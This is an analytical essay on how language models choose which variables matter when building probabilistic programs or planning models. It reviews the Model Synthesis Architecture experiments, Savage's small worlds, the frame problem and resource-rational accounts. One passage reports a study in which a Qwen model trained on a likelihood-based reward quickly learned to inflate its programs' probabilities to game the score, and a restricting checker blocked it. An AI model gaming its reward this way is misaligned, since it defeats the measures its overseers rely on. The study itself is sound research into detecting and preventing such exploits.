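A program that applies the injury at the wrong time can cancel its effect. Suppose each athlete's strength is 60, 100 or 140 with equal probability, and everyone tries equally hard. If Kay beat Avery, their strengths must be 100 and 60, 140 and 60, or 140 and 100. In a rematch, Kay pulls at 70% of full strength and wins in the first two cases but loses in the third (98 against 100), so Kay's chance is two in three. If the program also applies the injury to the first match, Kay must have won that match at 70% strength, which rules out the third case, and the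 program predicts a certain win in the rematch.

The published program for Kay's story may contain this mistake. Its English description limits the effect to later matches, but the name of the function that checks for past injuries ends in "inclusive", which suggests it also counts the current match.

### Three experiments with human judges

Wong and colleagues compared the system's answers with people's in three experiments. The stories covered tug-of-war, canoe racing and biathlon and became less explicit from one experiment to the next.

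| Experiment | What the story explains | Judges | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the variables, how they vary and how they combine | 78 | 18 |
| 2 | the names of the main variables | 80 | 18, with the same patterns of results |
| 3 | the names of the main variables, plus a new remark | 20 | 9, without biathlon |

Each story came with eight questions. Three were about the athletes' strength, three about their effort or shooting accuracy in a particular match, and two about the result of a new match. Participants gave five answers to each question on a scale from 0 to 100, so they could express uncertainty by spreading the answers out.

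The researchers ran the MSA ten times per story to simulate ten participants, each with its own program. They also had Llama answer the questions without a program, either directly or after reasoning step by step (chain of thought). In the first two experiments, they added a comparison with programs they had written by hand.

They compared people's answers with the system's using R², which measures how closely the average answers rise and fall together, and Wasserstein distance, which measures how far apart the full distributions are. To find out how much agreement was possible, they split the participants into random halves 1,000 times and compared the halves.

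By both measures, the MSA agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. Its R² generally fell within the 95% range for the random halves. This standard is fairly lenient because the human answers were noisy and the range was wide. In the third experiment, each half contained only ten people.

The MSA matched people better than Llama alone did in canoe racing, and the difference was largest in the third experiment. In biathlon, they matched people about equally well. Wong and colleagues suggest that Llama may have seen the tug-of-war problems during training, since researchers had published them widely, while the canoe problems were new.

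Llama without a program also seemed to overreact to surprises. In one canoe story, athlete A's team usually beat athlete C's but lost once. People judged C to be weaker than average, while Llama rated C particularly strong and predicted that C's team would win the next race. A program weighs the one loss against all the other results and can attribute it to low effort that day.

These comparisons don't isolate the benefit of the program. The MSA's prompts included complete worked examples, and the MSA could choose among eight descriptions, while Llama on its own got the instructions written for human participants. Llama also gave only five answers per question in each simulated session, while the MSA drew hundreds, which may partly explain why one distribution was smoother than the other. *Modeling Open World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, a later version of the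 study for the NeurIPS conference, also tests altered versions of the system and again finds that the MSA outperforms the base language model.

Llama-3.1-70B dates from 2024, and it is also unclear how much a newer language model would gain from writing a program. Wong and colleagues expect reasoning models to answer the questions better on their own and also to write better programs, but they leave open which improvement would be larger. *Language Is Not All You Need* (Tenenbaum, 2026) argues in general for having language models handle language and probabilistic programs do the reasoning.

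### How much the language model had to choose

The system is supposed to find what is relevant in a large body of knowledge, but the experiments made this fairly easy. Even in the second experiment, the stories included the names of the main variables. The worked examples came from the other sports, and all three sports have the same structure, with one variable that stays constant and one that changes between matches.

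Only the third experiment required new variables, and the remarks named them. Twenty people wrote 81 remarks that would change their own predictions, and the researchers kept nine. They chose remarks about a single athlete and a single new fact or event, and left out general ones, such as that it was raining. Llama had to work out how an injury or an energy drink affects performance, but it didn't have to realise that an unmentioned factor might matter. A delivery robot has a harder problem when nobody has told it that the floor could be wet, because it has to think of that possibility itself.

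The researchers also had to supply one of the abstractions. The first programs for the third experiment often failed to represent that an injury affects only later matches. The programs improved once the system had a library of functions for reasoning about time and an example of how to use it. Wong and colleagues say that the MSA could rearrange the concepts in its examples but struggled to invent new ones.

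The influence of the examples may also explain why removing details from the stories had so little effect on the MSA's answers. The R² between its average answers in the first two experiments was at least 0.95 for strength and match predictions, and between 0.76 and 0.92 for effort and shooting accuracy. People's answers changed more, especially in canoe racing, perhaps because they filled the gaps in different ways. Llama alone had a similar problem, since its answers varied too little at low temperatures (settings that make a language model's output less random). *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) also finds that language models' probability judgments vary much less than people's, even at different temperatures.

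### What the acceptance tests can catch

Llama scores its own descriptions of the relevant variables. The scoring prompt includes examples of good descriptions, but the score doesn't depend on data or on whether the resulting answers are correct. Scoring can help the system reject a description that is confused or that omits something Llama can identify as important when given the alternatives. But if Llama never produces a factor, all eight descriptions will lack it, and Llama is unlikely to score them lower for the omission. The PDDL reviewer that missed the same faults as the writer also had this weakness, although it could examine a finished plan.

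The test for the program is even weaker. The system accepts the first program that compiles and returns answers, so a program can pass even if it contradicts the description it came from. For example, one remark described a canoe racer called Quinn as a newcomer. In Llama's description, an inexperienced racer puts in less effort and is "probably less strong". The program instead defined an inexperienced racer as one whose effort and strength are both below certain thresholds. Given that Quinn is a newcomer, the program therefore assigns a probability of 1 to Quinn being weak, and it can't represent a strong beginner with poor technique.

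In theory, the MSA should choose the most useful model, which could mean balancing the expected accuracy of its answers against the computation needed to produce them, as resource-rational accounts of thinking propose. The version Wong and colleagues tested measures neither, but they suggest a later version could score programs by how much computation inference requires.

### Agreement with people as a measure

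Agreement with people is a sensible measure for a theory of how people think, because an accurate theory should predict when they will ignore a relevant variable. But in a system used to make decisions, copying that omission is a fault. If most people forget that a corridor is wet 5% of the time, a program that leaves this out will agree with them and send the robot across without accounting for the water.

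The stories also have no true answers to compare with, because the athletes are fictional and the new matches never take place. In the first experiment, the hand-written programs show what follows from the stated assumptions, because the researchers based the descriptions on those programs. The third experiment has no such reference, so the result that best supports the MSA's flexibility relies entirely on agreement with 20 people.

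Wong and colleagues introduce the task with a person choosing teammates for a boat race, but participants only reported what they believed and did not have to act on it. The experiment therefore did not test whether a missing variable would have changed a choice, or how much worse the outcome would have been. The researchers say that future versions could also be judged by whether their models are correct.

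### Scoring programs by accuracy and cost

One follow-up measures accuracy, though mostly against other programs. Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used a pipeline like the MSA to generate nearly 15,000 scenarios about sports, healthcare and general topics. For each question, a program computed a probability for every answer from 0 to 100. The researchers then trained small language models to give the same probabilities, by minimising

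L = −Σ pₖ log qₖ

where pₖ is the program's probability for answer k and qₖ is the language model's.

Training greatly reduced the models' errors on new patterns of evidence, measured as distance from the program's answer, and improved their agreement with people. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a far larger model, had larger errors than even Llama-3-8B before training. However, if a program leaves out a relevant variable, its answer still counts as correct, and Gemini is scored as less accurate for considering that variable. Better evidence for using the programs in training comes from seven outside benchmarks, where training improved accuracy or calibration (how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right). These results don't show that any particular program includes the right variables.

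When data are available, a system can check how well a program predicts them. *RefineStat* (2025) describes a system that has small language models write statistical programs and revises those that fail standard checks. The checks cover whether the inference algorithm worked reliably and how well the program predicts data it wasn't fitted to. Together they are a much stronger test than whether the program runs, but a question about three canoe races provides hardly any data to hold back for testing.

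Scoring programs by the probability they assign to the data creates another problem, because each program calculates its own probabilities and can inflate them. A valid model of the corridor might give a dry floor a probability of 0.95 and a wet one 0.05, which add up to 1. A program that outputs 1.9 and 0.1 gets a better score whether the floor is dry or wet, although its predictions are no better. Karwowski, Kaddar and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis*, trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model with this kind of score as its reward. In both training runs, the model began exploiting the score within the first few steps. A checker that restricts what programs can do rejected all 20 of the exploits the researchers collected and accepted a valid program. Such a checker makes the scores meaningful, but a program that passes it can still leave out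 wetness.

*Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026) explains how people form hypotheses and choose what to investigate as probabilistic reasoning over ideas expressed in a mixture of language and code. It reports that using language models for this kind of reasoning was the only approach that kept beliefs consistent and chose the best experiments with a manageable amount of computation. The MSA, by contrast, answers from a fixed report and can't gather more information, such as whether anyone else was injured.

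## Does delegation settle the choice of decision frame?

When a language model writes a small program to answer a question about rowers, it also chooses what the answer can depend on. Long before language models existed, decision theorists and philosophers asked how anyone could make that choice well, and they found the question hard to answer without circular reasoning.

### Savage's small worlds

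Savage's *Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954) builds a theory of rational choice from states of the world, consequences and acts. In one example, a cook making an omelette has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth, still in its shell, that may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first or throw it away. This frame has three acts and two states. If the cook doesn't know whether one rotten egg would spoil the whole omelette, Savage has each state specify that too, which makes four states.

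The theory has no rule for when to stop enlarging a decision frame. At the extreme, a person would make one decision, about how to live, after considering every policy in every possible state. Savage called this "utterly ridiculous" and assumed that people confine their attention to small worlds. He could not formulate criteria for choosing them and suspected that the choice depends on judgement and experience.

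Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argues that the theory applies only in small worlds, where people can examine in advance everything they might later learn. Binmore adds that a game is a small world almost by definition. A language model that turns a game's rules into a simulator therefore starts with a small world that someone else has chosen, so its success is weak evidence that it could choose one itself.

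Savage did define when a small world is adequate. The difficulty is that a consequence in a small world, such as owning a convertible, is really a gamble in the full one. Suppose Jones thinks that a sunny summer and a rainy one are equally likely, and that a convertible is worth 3 in a sunny summer and 1 in a rainy one, or 2 on average. A lottery ticket that pays a convertible if the summer is sunny is then worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. In a small world where a convertible is simply a prize worth 2, that valuation makes sense only if the chance of sun is 75%. In general, the small world gives an event B the probability

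Q(B) = P(B) × E(h − g | B) / E(h − g)

where P is the probability in the full world, E is an average over the full world, and h and g are the values of a better and a worse prize.

Jones's choices can be consistent even though the implied probability is wrong, so consistency within a small world is not enough to show that it is adequate. Savage's condition for adequacy is that the average advantage of one prize over another must be the same whichever small-world event occurs. He conceded that this condition seems impossible to verify without taking the full world "much too seriously".

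Shafer (1986) emphasises in *Savage Revisited* that people construct small worlds. He treats an analysis within a small world as an argument by analogy with a gambler in a game of chance, and the analogy may or may not be convincing.

### The frame problem

Artificial intelligence researchers met a related difficulty when they tried to describe actions in logic. In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes used the name "frame problem" for the narrow question of how to state what an action changes without also listing everything it leaves alone. Listing the unchanged properties for each action would take almost M × N extra statements for M actions and N properties. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, logicians have more or less solved this version. PDDL handles it with the convention that any fact not mentioned in an action's effects stays the same.

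Philosophers use the same name for the wider question of how an agent can consider only what is relevant. Dennett, in *Cognitive Wheels*, illustrates it with three robots that must each rescue a spare battery from a room with a time bomb:

- R1 pulls out the wagon that holds the battery. The bomb is on the same wagon, and R1 hasn't worked out that it will come too.
- R1D1 deduces the side effects of its plan. It has just proved that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls, and is working on another proof, when the bomb explodes.
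- R2D1 labels each implication as relevant or irrelevant, and the bomb explodes while it is still listing things to ignore.

R1 overlooks something, and the other two robots run out of time trying not to. Language-guided abstraction works rather like R2D1, because GPT-4 answers a separate question about each object type and texture, and it finishes only because someone gave it a finite list of them.

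Relevance also depends on context. When a robot takes a cup from a cupboard, the relevant effect is that it can now fill the cup if it is making tea, or that the shelf is now exposed if it is cleaning the cupboard. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that recognising a context means selecting relevant features within a broader context, which must itself be recognised, and that this leads to a regress.

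Jerry Fodor showed that the choice of predicates matters too. He defined a particle as a "fridgeon" whenever his fridge is switched on, so turning off the fridge changes every particle in the universe. The assumption that most actions leave most things unchanged is reasonable only with sensible predicates. Language models help because they tend to propose predicates like "the cupboard is open" rather than ones like "is a fridgeon".

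### Deciding how to decide

*How to Decide How to Decide How to* (Lipman, 1991) analyses a regress in the choice of decision procedures. Suppose a person can take $100 or a payment that is $0 if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. The person has all the information needed but would have to do a long calculation to use it. Doing the calculation is therefore a third option. If the person is unsure how much effort it will take, looking for a faster method is a fourth, and so on.

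Let D₀ be the set of original actions, and let each later set add to the previous one every way of investigating the uncertainty about it. Lipman asks whether this sequence ever reaches a complete set, which already includes every way of investigating the uncertainty about its own members. In general, even the union of all the finite levels is incomplete, because a procedure could investigate something new at every finite level and so belong to none of them. But Lipman proves that the sequence reaches a complete set if it continues far enough past the finite levels and the number of levels a single computation can draw on is limited. The theorist goes through this sequence, while the person deciding just picks whatever option seems best.

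This ends the regress but doesn't justify ending it there. The proof takes the person's perceptions as given, and Lipman accepts that they may be totally inaccurate. The proof also doesn't show how to construct the complete set. It concerns procedures for choosing among given actions, whereas a decision frame determines which actions and states the agent considers. Lipman leaves the origin of perceptions as an open problem and notes that even the order of a list can affect them. Someone with a list of 45,000 strategies will probably notice if the second is better than the first in every case, but may miss this if the better one is in row 20,000.

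### Trading accuracy against cost

Icard and Goodman (2015), in *A Resource-Rational Approach to the Causal Frame Problem*, propose a standard for choosing a smaller model. If P is the full model and P* a smaller one, the best P* minimises

KL(P ‖ P*) + c(P*)

KL measures how far the smaller model's predictions are from the full model's, and c is the penalty for using the smaller model. A variable is worth including only if it lowers KL by more than it raises c.

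In one example, an agent must guess whether Mary has her bicycle with her, given that she is wearing cycling gloves. She might be going cycling, or she might have lost her usual gloves. With one choice of probabilities, the full model gives a 67.3% chance that she has the bicycle, and a model that ignores the possibility of lost gloves gives 95.5%. The smaller model is much less accurate, but an agent that guesses by drawing a single sample from its model is right about 66% of the time with the smaller model and 56% with the full one. The smaller model exaggerates the probability of the more likely answer, so the agent chooses that answer more often. Averaged over many choices of probabilities, ignoring the possibility of lost gloves lowers the success rate by only about two percentage points. Leaving out a relevant variable can therefore be reasonable, depending on how the agent uses the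 model.

Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, apply the same idea to planning. They call a simplified version of a task a construal and define its value as

V(c) = U(π_c) − |c|

Here c is the set of causes and effects that the construal includes, |c| is their number, and π_c is the best plan according to the construal. U is the result of carrying out that plan in the real task. In one experiment, 161 people found their way through 12 mazes with seven obstacles each, then rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. They reported more awareness of the obstacles that the best construals include. In another experiment, the theory also predicted how well people remembered obstacles that were far from the best route but important for finding it.

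However, computing V(c) requires the real task. A maze with seven obstacles has 2⁷ = 128 construals, and evaluating each one means planning with it and then testing the plan in the complete maze. Doing this for all of them takes more work than planning once with every obstacle included. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) applies the theory to driving, where a construal that leaves out the cars in the passing lane can lead to a crash that only a model including those cars would predict. Ho and colleagues leave open how people find good construals, and Icard and Goodman call their own analysis a "god's eye" view.

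The trade-off therefore explains what makes a frame good, but only someone who already has the full model can use it directly to choose one. Developers with a simulator may have that model, as LIMEN's developers did when they compared candidate interfaces, but a robot in an unfamiliar building does not.

### The seven cases compared

The table shows one system or experiment for each of the seven ways of using a language model. The last column lists who or what could restore a distinction the language model has dropped.

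| Case | What the language model proposes | Evidence it sees | What accepts the proposal | What the test misses | What can restore a distinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-guided abstraction | relevant objects and textures | an instruction and a list of candidates | nothing, unless a person edits the list | any object wrongly hidden | a person, or a policy that keeps the full image |
| PDDL drafts by GPT-4 | predicates and action rules | descriptions of the robot and its actions | a syntax checker, then a person | rules that the person also overlooks | the person, or a failed plan in the real task |
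| pix2pred | predicates | images from demonstrations | a search that replans the demonstrated tasks | distinctions that no demonstration required | a person who adds a demonstration |
| Game simulators by Gemini | a program for the game | written rules and five random games | tests based on those games | errors that appear only in other positions | the written rules, or games between skilled players |
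| WorldCoder | rules for state changes and rewards | its own actions and their results | a fit to the record and a predicted route to the goal | rules it has not yet encountered | the environment, if the agent goes there |
| Chess variant with an unstated tiebreak | a program for the game | incomplete rules and random games | an exact match with those games | the tiebreak, if none of the games used it | someone who knows the full rules |
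| Model Synthesis Architecture | variables and a probabilistic program | a story, questions and worked examples | the language model's own score, then a check that the program runs | a factor absent from every draft | a person who mentions it |

### Has the choice only moved?

One possible objection is that delegation just moves the choice into a system whose criterion nobody has stated. Fodor made a similar complaint about theories that appeal to human limitations. A mind with limited resources has to ignore most of what it knows, but that doesn't explain which parts it should ignore. Fodor was not discussing language models, so applying his complaint to them extends it.

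The objection fits language-guided abstraction and the Model Synthesis Architecture best, because in both the main check on relevance is a language model's own judgment. It fits pix2pred less well, because anyone can read its formula for selecting predicates and work out the formula's biases, including its tendency to drop predicates like "HasSpace". But the formula applies only to predicates that a language model has proposed, and nobody has written down how the model arrives at those.

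An unstated criterion can still be a good one. Savage doesn't state a criterion either when he appeals to judgement and experience, and people rely on such judgement all the time. They can also measure its reliability, as the graduate students did for GPT-4 when they counted the errors in its PDDL drafts. The objection therefore shows only that these choices lack a justification in advance, not that they are bad.

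It also overstates how much people have delegated, because in three of the studies researchers had already made part of the choice. They wrote the candidate list for language-guided abstraction. In another PDDL study, they stated the purpose that determined which details GPT-4o could drop. For the Model Synthesis Architecture, they selected remarks that named the new factor.

### A habit of relevance

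A different answer is that the regress ends because the language model doesn't deliberate about which frame to use. It has learned from a large amount of text which things tend to matter together, and it produces a list from those associations. The closest published view is the hypothesis behind the Model Synthesis Architecture, a hypothesis Wong and colleagues credit to Tyler Brooke-Wilson (2023). They propose that people use large-scale statistical associations to retrieve relevant knowledge, then reason carefully within the small model they build from it. The claim that this ends the regress goes beyond their proposal, which they present as an account of how people think.

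This is a convincing account of how the process stops. R2D1 fails because it considers each irrelevant fact in order to dismiss it, while a trained network can produce "wet floor" without first rejecting the colour of the walls. Fodor's argument also concerns reasoning over sentence-like representations, which a neural network need not use, although some philosophers think the frame problem arises for networks too. Newer language models do reason at length before they answer, so they also need a way to stop reasoning, but training can shape that too.

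But a coin toss or a rule that robots always ignore the floor would also stop the regress, so a habit needs further justification. The most plausible one is its record on similar problems. Icard and Goodman suggest something like this to explain why people overlook alternative causes even when the mistake is serious. People may adjust how much detail they consider to the general type of question, not to each question separately. Such a policy could be sensible overall and still fail badly in a particular case.

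The record also has to come from problems like the current one. Training text contains plenty about slippery floors, which is some reason to expect a language model to mention them, but not to expect it to mention a tiebreak that one researcher added to an obscure chess variant. Training text may also leave out the causes that people tend to neglect, since it covers what people bother to write about.

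### Can feedback supply the justification?

If the language model's first choice has no justification, the results of using it might provide one. Several of the systems are built on this idea, and WorldCoder's limit on the number of actions needed to reach a goal is a formal version of it. However, that limit holds only if the true rules are among the programs the agent considers, so the agent's state descriptions must already be rich enough to express those rules.

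Feedback from a planner is weaker than feedback from the world, because a planner can't detect that its rules omit a precondition. Savage's small worlds have the same weakness. In his example, Jones's choices are consistent by every test but imply the wrong chance of sun.

Outcomes can contradict a model in ways that nobody anticipated, but the agent has to notice. The delivery robot whose average reward matched its forecast had no obvious reason to look for a missing variable. Even a failed prediction shows only that something is wrong. Icard and Goodman cite evidence that people often add a new cause when they meet an apparent contradiction. This is a practical way to repair a frame without comparing every alternative, but it requires a candidate cause and comes after the first bad outcome.

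Feedback provides the best justification of the three, but a limited one. If an agent passes many tests drawn from the situations it will face, that is good evidence that its frame rarely fails in them. The evidence becomes much weaker if a planner then seeks out different situations, as the tiebreak showed. Someone also has to choose the tests and the measure of success, which is again a choice about what matters. This doesn't restart the whole regress, because a test can expose a missing rule that its designer never thought of. The designer only has to let the agent act in enough of the right situations and record what happens.

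### When the proposer and the checker make the same mistake

An omission gets through if the proposer makes it and the test then misses it:

P(undetected) = P(omitted) × P(missed | omitted)

The errors are independent if the test is equally likely to lack the case that would expose an omission whether or not the proposer has made that omission. Suppose a language model leaves wetness out of 10% of its simulators, and the simulators are tested against a record of 20 corridor crossings, which has a 36% chance of containing no wet floor. If the errors are independent, 3.6% of the simulators omit wetness and still pass.

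Now suppose the language model reads the same 20 crossings before it writes the simulator, and leaves wetness out only when all of them are dry. It still leaves wetness out in 10% of cases, but the test now misses every one of them. The two errors are correlated only because the model and the test use the same record. Testing on new crossings would make the test independent again, just as fresh data exposed some faulty simulators in the experiments with walls and sticky patches.

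Using one language model for both jobs adds another source of correlation. If each draft had an independent 10% chance of omitting a factor, all eight drafts in the Model Synthesis Architecture would omit it only once in 100 million stories. But if the language model never considers the factor in a tenth of stories, all eight drafts omit it in those stories. The language model's own scores are unlikely to reveal the omission.

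Switching to another company's language model may not help much. Models from several developers all left out the chess tiebreak because the written rules they were given omitted it. But a language model can usefully check its own work if it gets different evidence. PDDLCoder's reviewer did this by judging the finished plan instead of the PDDL files.

A person is a more independent checker in some respects, particularly one who knows the building or has played the game. But people and language models share many assumptions, since the models learned from human writing. The best protection against a shared blind spot is a test whose outcome doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of what is relevant, such as sending the robot across the corridor on many different days.

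### Answering a question about relevance

In *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, Oka (2025) tested directly whether language models can tell what is relevant. Each of 13 models played a city guide and had to say which of ten facts affected a visitor's route to a library. The facts included a broken-down car, delayed trains, an apartment building that could collapse at any moment and mimosa in bloom. Oka then told the model that the path by a café was closed and that the visitor also wanted to take a train to a museum.

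GPT-4o scored the answers on six criteria worth ten points each, such as selecting relevant information and adapting to changes. Over five attempts, OpenAI's o3 averaged 53.6 out of 60, GPT-4o 47.0, Gemini 2.0 Flash 44.6 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 41.0. The small open models averaged between 0 and 28. Oka concludes that some language models may be developing the ability to give meaningful and stable answers to such problems.

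GPT-4o was therefore grading its own answers as well as the other models'. Oka replaced the models' names with numbers, which prevents favouritism based on a name, but GPT-4o may still overlook the same important fact both as a guide and as a grader.

The task also leaves out the hardest part of choosing a frame, which is coming up with the facts to consider. The models only have to sort the ten facts listed in the prompt, whereas a planner's designer has to think of the collapsing building. The prompt also contains no map, so answers can't be checked against a correct route. A fluent explanation can score well even if the directions would take the visitor past the collapsing building.

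These models date from 2025 or earlier, and a current one would probably score higher, but the same gap would remain. A more informative test would use the value that Ho and colleagues define. The language model would choose what to represent, a planner would find the best plan within that frame, and the researchers would run the plan in a full simulation that included a few rare but important hazards. The score would be the plan's result minus a penalty for the frame's complexity, so a model that omitted the building would lose points only when the omission led to a worse route.
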